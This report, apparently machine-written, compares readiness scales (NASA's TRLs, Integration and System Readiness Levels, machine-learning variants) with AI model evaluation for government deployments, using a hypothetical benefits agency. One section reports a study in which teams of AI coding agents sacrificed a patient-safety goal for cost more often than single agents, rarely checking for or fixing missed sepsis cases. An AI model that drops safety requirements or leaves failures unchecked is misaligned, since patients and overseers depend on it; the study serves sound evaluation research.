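# Integration Readiness Levels for High-Stakes Government AI: What Checks on the Whole System Add to Model Evaluation

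## The decision to deploy, and what model evaluation tells a government agency

A readiness scale is an ordered set of levels, each with its own standard of evidence, for judging whether a technology can move to the next stage of development or use. NASA's Technology Readiness Levels grade how far engineers have demonstrated a single technology. The later Integration Readiness Levels, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, grade how well two technologies work together. Public bodies now face a related problem with AI systems, such as those that screen patients or check benefit claims. These systems depend on approvals, staff and oversight as well as software, but the usual tests cover only the software. The question is whether a readiness scale that also covered approvals, staff and oversight would change decisions to deploy or stop a system.

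A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims for housing support each month, and about 500 of them contain errors that matter. A vendor offers a model that reads every claim and flags the suspicious ones, which a caseworker must review before the agency pays. On past claims, the model caught 90 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. Those are respectable figures, and they imply 830 flags a month, 450 right and 380 wrong. If the agency's caseworkers can review only 300 flagged claims a month, the queue grows by 530 every month, and nearly half the households in it submitted sound claims. The agency cannot predict this backlog from the accuracy figures alone, because it also needs to know how many claims its caseworkers can review.

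The agency in this example is the receiving institution, which is the organization (an agency, clinic, school system or military unit) that will operate the AI system and answer for its results. Before the system goes live, the project should pass a gate, a review at which a named authority decides whether it may go on to the next stage. In this go or no-go decision, the authority can let the project proceed, let it proceed within limits (such as a pilot in one office), or stop it.

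### What model evaluation covers in late 2026

Model evaluation tests an AI model for accuracy, robustness, dangerous capabilities and behaviour, apart from the organisation that will use it. Much of it consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In red-teaming, people or other programs attack a model to draw harmful output from it. Developers report the results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Government institutes also run their own tests, often before release.

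The system cards show roughly what developers look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with evaluations under the company's policy on catastrophic risk. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming and retested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods. It also compared Astra's answers with its predecessor's on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers.

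Government testing has a narrower focus. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrates on capabilities that matter for national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do in the worst case, but the tested version may differ from the one a benefits agency would buy.

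The results are also hard to obtain. The centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models. The White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models.

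The benefits agency can still learn a good deal from model evaluation. Benchmarks help it discard weak models early. Red-teaming results give some evidence of whether a claimant could manipulate the system through an uploaded letter. A test on the agency's own past claims is probably the most useful evaluation it can commission, since no public benchmark contains its forms or rules. A bad result on that test is a sound reason to stop, though other reasons to stop may remain even after a good one.

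### Accuracy on one try and accuracy every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model answers correctly on a single try. An agency that applies one model to thousands of similar claims also needs to know whether the model will treat them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, following a formatting rule or reading a sign.

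Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants make surface changes, such as new names or reordered clauses, that don't change the logic or difficulty. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools.

The strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer on one prompt and none on the other three. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly,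 or 96 per cent, but the chance of drawing four correct tries on the prompt with the error is 5/15, so the family score is one third.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models also widened a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen had to be right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the table, fell from 68.7 per cent to 18.6. The top five solved every family at least once, so the models seldom lacked the ability altogether.

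Astra's strict score dropped from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent when Kelly and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model works through before answering. An agency that lowers this setting to save money gets a less reliable system under the same product name. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills, though among the easiest for people. This is a problem for an agency whose claimants send in photographs of rent receipts.

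These figures are not error rates for benefit claims, because the researchers selected prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. The exam therefore concentrates on weak spots, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. The results also don't show that caseworkers would be more consistent. People answered the original prompts correctly 90.8 per cent of the time on one attempt, but the researchers didn't test them on repeated attempts or on the variants.

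The remedy for this weakness is more model evaluation. The benefits agency could run each test claim several times, reword the claims, and set a minimum for consistency as well as accuracy. It could do this without knowing anything about its own staffing. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust a headline score, but it does little to justify adding a check on the institution.

### The same model alone and in a team

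Many organisations now run models as agents that use tools to carry out multi-step work, and sometimes as teams of agents that divide a job between them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks and found that the teams were more effective but kept less closely to ethical standards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the same tasks to find out why.

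In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions set a safety goal, to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases, the minimum for the safety goal, would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

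A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and handed each to a separate coding agent, with every agent running on the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from Anthropic. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and the teams scored lower:

| Model | Change in sepsis safety score, team compared with single agent |
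|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

A second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation, gave smaller gaps of 3 to 17 points. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest on this task. On ten consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller or absent for other models. Neither a model's results when working alone nor its team results on another task would have predicted how much its performance dropped in a team.

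Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for when each person in a group leaves a problem to someone else. A model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, and it shrank to about 4 after accounting for the three behaviours. The explanation holds less well for the recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for about 16 per cent of the gap and the effect was not statistically significant.

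A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did mutual review, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Reassigning responsibilities worked best. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the single-agent range.

All the models came from Anthropic, which has since released newer ones. The tasks also forced a conflict between safety and cost, so a lower safety score partly means that the team chose savings. The study involved no human staff, so it offers little evidence about a benefits office. It is still relevant to what an evaluation of a single model can establish, because the same model's safety record changed when the work was divided differently, and the deploying organisation decides how to divide the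 work.

### Four combinations of model and institution

An agency could test the model and the receiving institution together, but such tests take time and staff, and a requirement that never changes an outcome wastes both. To find out whether a check on the institution changes outcomes, it helps to treat two questions as yes or no: whether the model passes its evaluation, and whether the institution is ready to operate the system.

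| Model | Institution | Decision on model evaluation alone | Decision with a check on the institution as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Ready | Proceed | Proceed |
| Passes | Unready | Proceed | Stop, or proceed within limits |
| Fails | Ready | Stop | Stop |
| Fails | Unready | Stop | Stop |

The decisions differ only in the second row. The benefits agency belongs in that row because its model passed, but it has enough caseworkers for only 300 of the 830 reviews it needs to do each month. A check on the institution would have led it to hire first or to start with a third of the claims. If the model had flagged claims little better than chance, the evaluation would have stopped the project, however many caseworkers the agency had. A failed deployment therefore supports a readiness scale only if it belongs in the second row, however badly the agency was run.

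A fault counts against the model if a tester who knew nothing about the agency could have found it, as with the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured. It counts as unreadiness if finding it requires examining the agency's legal powers, staff, equipment or procedures. Deployments that went ahead with no serious evaluation of the software belong in the lower half of the table if an ordinary accuracy test would have stopped them.

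The other difficulty is hindsight, because almost any institution looks unready after a failure. The evidence of unreadiness must have been available to the decision-makers when they decided whether to deploy. The benefits agency example easily meets this condition, since the agency knew how many caseworkers it employed. In real cases the records are often thinner, and whether anyone could have known in time is sometimes the hardest part to establish.

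## NASA's Technology Readiness Levels and the reviews that use them

NASA began to grade new technologies in the 1970s, partly because its researchers and mission planners disagreed about how much proof a device needed before it could fly. A NASA researcher drew up the first scale in 1974, and the agency formally defined its seven levels in 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. NASA published the nine-level version in 1995. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces its spread to the US Department of Defense, which required the levels in all new procurement programmes from 2001, and later to industries from oil and gas to consumer electronics.

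The table lists NASA's definitions alongside the history of one system, terrain relative navigation, which lets a Mars lander find its position by matching pictures from its descent with images taken from orbit. The dates come from *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023). A breadboard is a rough working assembly of parts that doesn't try to match the final shape.

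| TRL | NASA's definition | Terrain relative navigation | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Study of pinpoint landing on Mars | 1989 |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Concept and desired performance set out | 2004 |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | Matching of descent pictures to orbital images | 2005 |
| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in a laboratory | Algorithms run afterwards on data from a rocket flight | 2007 |
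| 5 | Component or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | Real-time system on prototype hardware | 2013 |
| 6 | System or subsystem prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Real-time test on a helicopter over varied terrain | 2015 |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in the target environment | Two pinpoint landings of a test rocket | 2015 |
| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified for flight | Flight unit built, tested and verified | 2020 |
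| 9 | Actual system proven in mission operations | Landing of the Mars 2020 rover | 2021 |

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that put the new technology under most stress, and engineers can often create it on the ground. The navigation system took 26 years to reach level 6, including 15 between levels 1 and 2, and then reached level 7 in the same year. TRLs form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them, so a system at level 6 is further along than one at level 3 but not necessarily twice as ready.

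A readiness level also applies only to stated requirements. A technology may qualify for Earth orbit and still be unproven for the surface of Mars. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, equipment that has flown drops from level 9 to level 5 when engineers use it in a different design or environment. It can regain a level or two if analysis shows that the differences are small. Public agencies could apply the same rule to AI. A model that has checked benefit claims for years in one country would have to requalify for its rating in another, where the forms, rules and claimants differ.

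### Ratings and decisions

A TRL describes what engineers have demonstrated, but someone must still decide whether the project continues. NASA makes that decision at Key Decision Points, the gates between project phases. Technical reviews supply much of the evidence. At the Preliminary Design Review, reviewers examine whether the proposed design can meet the mission's requirements before the project enters detailed design.

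The technology assessment behind these reviews starts when the mission is still a concept. Engineers divide the planned system into subsystems and components and rate each one. They then estimate how much work, money and time it would take to raise the low-rated ones to the level the project needs, and how likely the attempt is to fail. NASA repeats the assessment as the design develops and makes the final rating just before the Preliminary Design Review.

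By that review, new technology should have reached TRL 6. Before TRL 6, engineers are still finding out whether the idea works under realistic stress, and afterwards they can follow the standard steps of building an engineering unit and then a flight unit. A project that settles its design too early may end up with a spacecraft built around a part that never works. Most NASA projects meet the expectation. In GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024), 11 projects reported critical technologies, meaning new or newly applied technologies that a system cannot do without. By their own assessment, nine of those projects had brought these technologies to TRL 6 in time for the review.

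A project can continue even if a technology misses the level. GAO advises managers to switch to a mature alternative, agree with the users on a looser requirement, or keep developing the technology before they commit to a product. Managers can also reject a technology that has reached a high level. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), a study of military and commercial technologies, describes how Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much.

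US law gives the rating more force for major weapons programmes. GAO explained in 2020 that such a programme cannot enter full development until the responsible official certifies, based on an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. The benefits agency in the earlier example had a good test result for its model, but no official has to certify a result of that kind.

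### Components, systems and the people who run them

NASA's guidance applies TRLs to whole systems as well as components, although engineers often treat them as a measure of single components, as Olechowski and colleagues did. Beauchamp and Frerking explain that a component tested in isolation can reach level 5 at most. A system can reach level 6 if engineers test it as a system. It can also reach level 6 through analysis if all its new parts have reached level 5 against the system's requirements, the interfaces are standard engineering, and no new behaviour emerges when the parts work together.

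A system can also rate no higher than its lowest-rated part. If engineers have never assembled the parts, the system rates lower still, and senior engineers judge how much lower. Two instruments at level 6, for example, form a system below level 6 if nobody has yet connected them. Some teams that propose science missions to NASA rate only their components and present the result as the level of the whole system. NASA's advice on proposals lists this among the common major weaknesses that its reviewers find.

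The scale therefore covers integration, but only of the technical system. NASA includes human-factors specialists in its assessments to consider users, but none of the nine levels requires the operating organisation to have enough staff, the legal authority to act, or a person with the power to halt the system. This omission probably matters less at NASA, which operates many of the spacecraft it develops, than at an agency that buys a finished product from a vendor. The *TMaF Overview* (2025) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, supplements the TRL with separate levels for procurement, funding and user adoption.

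An agency could instead count its own caseworkers and their monthly workload as part of the "environment" in which a prototype must work. A pilot at level 7 would then have exposed the limit of 300 reviews a month, and the benefits agency would have needed no second scale. This is a sensible way to run a pilot, but it depends on the assessor thinking to define the environment that broadly, when NASA's definition suggests physical conditions such as cold, vibration and the surface of a planet. A pilot can also run smoothly for months without anyone checking whether the agency has the legal power to do what the software recommends.

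### How well maturity predicts outcomes

The best-known evidence that these ratings matter comes from GAO's 1999 study. The auditors asked the managers of 23 technologies to rate how mature each had been when it entered product development. Nineteen came from five weapons programmes and four from commercial products. The ratings ran from TRL 2 to TRL 9. Programmes whose key technologies stood at levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their targets for cost, schedule and performance, while those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. GAO had enough data to give figures for four products:

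| Product | TRLs of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The munition shows how the damage came about. It was supposed to find distant tanks by their sound, but when the program began, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies. The Army did not build a prototype until more than six years later, well into the phase meant for engineering and manufacturing.

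GAO's 2020 guide also has a table of cost and schedule results, but after twenty more years of use it covers the same four products with the same figures. The guide does add separate cases, such as the Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme of 14 weapons and a network. Halfway through its schedule, after $12 billion of spending, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled in 2011.

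Four products are weak evidence for a general rule, and GAO chose the commercial firms because they were already known for developing products well. The managers also rated their technologies after they knew how the projects had gone, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. The Comanche had other problems because the Army changed the program's scope, funding and pace. The helicopter's engine and rotor, both at level 5, contributed little to the overruns.

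Larger studies have had similar results. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes, which found that programmes whose technology had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. Those with less mature technology averaged 32 per cent growth in development cost and a 20-month delay. A study of 37 weapon systems found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

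Something other than the gate may explain the success. In GAO's better cases, managers could wait for a technology or relax a requirement, and product teams could refuse technology that wasn't ready. Hughes held back its satellite while it developed the solar cells, which took over ten years. An organisation that patient would probably run its projects well even without a numbered scale. The Comanche's managers had to meet fixed requirements that only immature sensors and electronics could satisfy, so they could have done little about a problem they learned of from a rating of 3.

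Olechowski and colleagues cite a study by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and the quality or performance of the programme. Mature technology is still associated with better outcomes, and the two findings are compatible if many programmes carry out the assessment and then go ahead regardless of the result.

Weapons programmes often go ahead with immature technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route meant to deliver a prototype or a usable system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes (45 per cent) entered it with immature technologies, some at TRL 3 or 4. GAO counts TRL 7 as mature, or TRL 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space. Of the eight still on the route, seven still had immature technologies.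 Eleven programmes started without having identified their critical technologies, including an Army combat vehicle programme that took seven years to do so.

The fast-track policy does not clearly require mature technology at the start, so these programmes broke no rule. GAO recommended that the policy either require it or have immature parts developed separately, and the Department of Defense agreed. The F-15EX fighter programme supports this advice, since it entered with technologies at TRL 7 or above and reached full production within five years. But a formal maturity requirement does not guarantee speed. Major weapons programmes face a legal test of maturity, yet their average time from start to first delivery has risen to just over 12 years. GAO attributes delays in some of them to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results.

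### What practitioners find difficult

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations that use TRLs: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They sorted the interviewees' complaints about TRLs into 15 problems. With at most seven people interviewed in any one company, the study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Several of the problems would also affect any readiness scale for public agencies.

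Technologies often reach a gate below the required level. The organisation can then cancel, delay, or issue a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a required condition. At BP, a waiver needed a report and 15 signatures, including those of engineers, independent verifiers and vice-presidents. At the Department of Defense, the official in charge of the gate made the decision, relying on the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. The researchers found no formal procedure at the other organisations, although all of them could expect to face the situation. An organisation that sets strict levels but has no rule for exceptions has to improvise the important decision of whether to proceed.

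TRL ratings depend on who gives them. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". At Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition disagreed about whether it required a physical test or only a simulation. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2026) warns that incentives tend to lead sellers to overstate ratings and applicants for research funds to understate them. Beauchamp and Frerking report a similar split within NASA, where technologists overestimate readiness and flight project teams are too cautious. An agency that accepts a vendor's own rating should expect it to be high.

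The weakest-link rule drew complaints as well. BP's engineers needed new valves for a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, and the valves were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them undersea. The rule therefore put the whole preventer at TRL 3, which alarmed senior management, although a short test in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to TRL 5. The rating correctly identified the weakest part but did not show how long it would take to fix, which is why NASA adds a separate estimate of difficulty.

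Interviewees also said that assessments neglected the connections between parts. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes on "poor interface management". NASA's rules for level 6 cover interfaces, so the fault lies partly in how companies apply the scale. John Deere's engineers tried calculating a score for the whole system, the System Readiness Level, but gave up when they could not make the mathematics work.

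### Versions made for AI

Software has never fitted the scale well. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, NASA removed software levels from its best-practice guide because software engineers did not use them as a standard, although the agency's engineering requirements have included separate definitions for software. Machine learning is harder still to fit to the scale because a model's performance can fall when the incoming data change, even if the code stays the same.

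In the early 2020s Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels to deal with this. Their scale runs from 0 (first principles) to 9 (a deployed system under continuous monitoring). At level 4 a team must replace clean research data with noisy real-world data, and at level 5 the model must work as part of a larger product. At each level, reviewers from several disciplines decide whether a project advances. They can also send it back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. As in NASA's rule, a system rates no higher than its least mature essential part.

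This process covers more of an AI system's life than a benchmark does because it continues after launch, but it is still a process for the people who build the system. The reviews draw on the developer's internal records, which a buyer seldom sees, and the monitoring at level 9 tracks changes in data and performance. A welfare office could receive a level 9 system with excellent monitoring of the model and still have nobody free to read the alerts.

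Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combined Lavin's levels with two other scales and built an automatic classifier to apply the result. One language model reads a description of a project and assigns a level from 1 to 9 according to where the technology has worked, from paper studies to sustained operation. Six more look for stated defects, each in one area: the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each can leave the level alone or cap it at 6 or 4. Ordinary program code then takes the minimum:

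level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level the evidence supports, and c₁ to c₆ are the six caps. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A final model then reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it. A project that has run a successful pilot (ℓ = 7) but reports that its right to use the data is unclear (a cap of 4) rates 4. An average would have let the strong results offset the legal problem. Taking a minimum also suits an ordinal scale because it uses only the order of the levels, though someone still has to judge that a given defect deserves a 4 and not a 6.

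Vasquez and colleagues tried the classifier on ten graduate theses from a Mexican research centre. A single language model using an earlier adaptation of the TRLs for AI gave them an average of 6.2 and placed six at level 7, which implies a prototype working in its real setting. It rated one thesis at level 7 because the algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The panel of models gave an average of 4.5. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the panel found an admission, missed by the single model, that the validation data were unbalanced, and lowered the rating from 5 to 4. The lower ratings are more plausible for student work, but the researchers had no expert ratings to compare them with, so the test cannot show which method was more accurate.

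The six areas partly describe the user, since they include the legality of the data and the availability of expert knowledge. They omit the number of staff who will review the output, the procedure for appeals, and the legal power to act on a result. The classifier also treats missing information as neutral, so a project whose description never mentions the legality of its data receives no cap for it. This is fair to a thesis, whose writer had no reason to discuss the matter, but at a review gate it would reward a vendor for leaving out bad news.

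In regulated fields, by contrast, a project must state its certification to rise above level 7. The benefits agency could write a similar rule that no system goes beyond a pilot until the agency has shown that its caseworkers can review every claim the model is likely to flag.

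## Integration Readiness Levels and the dispute over a single system score

Two technologies can each work well on their own and still fail when engineers connect them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999. One program calculated how hard each thruster firing had pushed the spacecraft, and another used those figures to work out its course. The thruster program gave its figures in pound-seconds, but the navigation program treated them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), it came within about 57 kilometres, and it could not have survived below 80.

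A group at the Stevens Institute of Technology, led by the systems engineer Brian Sauser, used the orbiter to argue that engineers should grade connections as well as components. In *Determining System Interoperability using an Integration Readiness Level*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2006) put one of the two technologies at TRL 8 and the other at TRL 9, the top two levels of NASA's scale. They rated the connection between them at only 5 on a new scale that then had seven levels. This rating was a rough estimate because they lacked details of how the software transferred its data. They reasoned that the connection had passed level 3 but not reached level 6, and assumed level 5 for simplicity.

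In 2007 Ryan Gove, also at Stevens, worked with Sauser and José Ramirez-Marquez to compare the scale with three older measures of integration. None of the four met all the requirements they had set, so they extended their own scale to nine levels. The same year, a US Navy office and the contractor Northrop Grumman joined the group to turn the idea into a working method (Sauser, 2012, *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools*). The Navy office was developing mission modules, interchangeable packages of sensors, weapons and unmanned vehicles, for the Littoral Combat Ship. It had to connect many existing products to new ones, and could learn little about those connections from each product's TRL.

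### The nine levels

An Integration Readiness Level (IRL) describes a single connection between two technologies. *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) sorts the nine levels into three groups. Engineers define the connection in the semantic group, make it conform to its specification in the syntactic group, and show that it works in use in the pragmatic group.

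| IRL | Group | What engineers have established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic | Which technologies will connect, and through what medium |
| 2 | Semantic | How each can influence the other through that medium |
| 3 | Semantic | A common language, so that each can interpret the other's data |
| 4 | Syntactic | A way to check that the data received match the data sent |
| 5 | Syntactic | Control over starting, maintaining and ending the connection |
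| 6 | Syntactic | Exchange of the right information, with units labelled and formats translated |
| 7 | Syntactic | Proof that the connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | Pragmatic | A successful demonstration of the whole system in its environment |
| 9 | Pragmatic | Successful use in real missions |

Sauser and colleagues say that many failed integrations never get past level 3 because people assume that two systems that can exchange data are fully integrated. The orbiter's navigation software could read the thruster file, but the programmers had not followed the written specification that set its units. NASA's investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the thruster software from end to end. An assessor could have noticed the missing test before launch, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

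Level 7 matters most for a gate, and its definition has changed. In 2009 it required engineers to have verified and validated the connection "with sufficient detail to be actionable". By 2012 Sauser had replaced that phrase with "an acquisition/insertion decision can be made", where insertion means putting a technology into a larger system. Under the new wording, an authority has enough evidence to decide at level 7, but the definition does not specify which authority or require approval. Sauser (2016) still used the earlier version in *System Readiness Level*, a talk on security screening at checkpoints.

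Projects are often under pressure by the time they reach this level. Sauser and colleagues write that many programmes cut end-to-end testing short to stay on schedule, and that there is a trend towards waiving requirements that a system has failed to meet late in its design. They hoped a rigorous scale would counter this. The scale can at least show what evidence is missing, but officials can still waive the requirements.

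### How the developers tested the scale

Gove and colleagues applied the nine levels to past projects, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two systems on the Hubble Space Telescope. They reported that IRLs revealed the weak connections, while the older measures would have missed the root causes. This is modest evidence, because the assessors already knew how each project had turned out and the group itself used the orbiter to illustrate why the scale was needed. To show that IRLs help with go or no-go decisions, researchers would also have to rate many successful projects and find that few of them scored low.

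The group then wrote 79 criteria to help assessors choose a level, drawing on engineering standards and discussions with specialists. They asked 33 experts, 13 from government and 20 from industry, to rate each criterion as critical (nobody can assess the level without it), essential, enhancing or desirable, or to say that it did not apply. A third of the experts had more than 20 years of experience.

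Respondents agreed most about the highest levels. For level 8, 85 per cent called it critical that all the connected systems meet the overall requirements in an operational environment. For level 7, 61 per cent called a successful end-to-end demonstration critical. They agreed much less about the middle of the scale. At level 4, no more than 27 per cent called any single criterion critical, and Sauser and colleagues concluded that the important evidence there depends on the type of project. An assessor would therefore find it harder to justify choosing level 4 over level 5 than level 7 over level 8.

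The experts worked from a fixed list of criteria and could not propose their own or move one to a different level. Sauser and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the wording in different ways or judged the criteria by the kind of integration they knew best. The survey measured opinions about evidence, and did not test whether two assessors would give the same connection the same rating or whether projects with high ratings later succeeded.

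### Technical connections and the people around them

The scale's 79 criteria deal with matters such as interface diagrams, data formats, test plans and error rates. Only two concern who does the work, and both refer to the team that integrates and tests the system. Only 12 per cent of the experts called the team's roles critical at level 1, and only 3 per cent did so at level 2.

The criterion that comes closest to addressing the receiving institution is the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system. Only 6 per cent of the experts considered a draft of it critical at level 1, and 12 per cent considered the full version critical at level 4. No criterion covers whether the operator has the legal authority to act on the system's output, enough staff to review it, or a person with the power to halt the system. At level 9 the system must have shown "operational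 effectiveness and suitability", which a generous assessor could take to include staffing. But level 9 is the last on the scale, two levels above the one at which the authority decides.

The loss of the orbiter shows why this omission matters. The units error was the root cause, but NASA's board also listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators, poor training and poor communication. The same operations project was running three Mars missions at once. The orbiter's navigators had missed its design reviews and had not helped test the ground software. In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the thruster files, the team could see that something was wrong with them. The navigators pursued the problem by e-mail instead of through the formal reporting system. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but they had not prepared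 for one and did not carry it out. Even a perfect assessment of the interface would not have shown that the team was too stretched to follow up a warning.

Existing equipment can be as much of an obstacle as existing staff. *Implementation of a Methodology Supporting a Comprehensive System of Systems Maturity Analysis* (Forbes, Volkert and colleagues, 2009) describes new light rail cars for Boston, built from mature and well-understood components. The prototype met its requirements but had four years of braking problems and derailments. One reason was that its wheels did not suit the tracks, which no longer matched their original specification after years of use. A public agency can have the same trouble with a product designed for its written procedures if its staff no longer follow them.

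In *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*, Ross (2016), a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that the IRL definitions lean too heavily towards information technology. He proposes that the word "interface" should also cover a system's links with organisation, training, personnel and policy. But his criteria for the nine levels still consist of diagrams, models and tests, and he does not say what evidence would establish these wider links. In his worked example, a laser weapon, he rates the links between parts such as the laser, its cooling and its controls, along with the atmosphere and the target.

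A scale that covers approvals, staffing and oversight would therefore extend the IRL, and its developers could not rely on the evidence for the original. (Other engineers have proposed separate scales for people, such as Human Readiness Levels.) The benefits agency's model, for example, could send every flag to the case-management system in the right format, with no record lost, and earn an IRL of 8 even while the queue of unreviewed claims grew by 530 a month.

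### From many ratings to one score

A large system has dozens of TRLs and IRLs, and managers want to know how ready the whole system is. The Stevens group proposed the System Readiness Level (SRL) to tell them. In 2006 the group hoped to base it on expert judgement. They chose 26 combinations of two technologies and a connection, and asked 30 experts to assign each to one of five stages of development, but only a third replied. The group later adopted a formula, which *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) sets out in full.

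The calculation begins by dividing every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. For each technology, it multiplies the IRL of every link by the TRL of the technology at the other end, and averages the results. Each technology also counts as perfectly linked to itself. The SRL is the average of these scores across all the technologies:

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) / nᵢ

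SRL = (SRL₁ + SRL₂ + … + SRLₙ) / n

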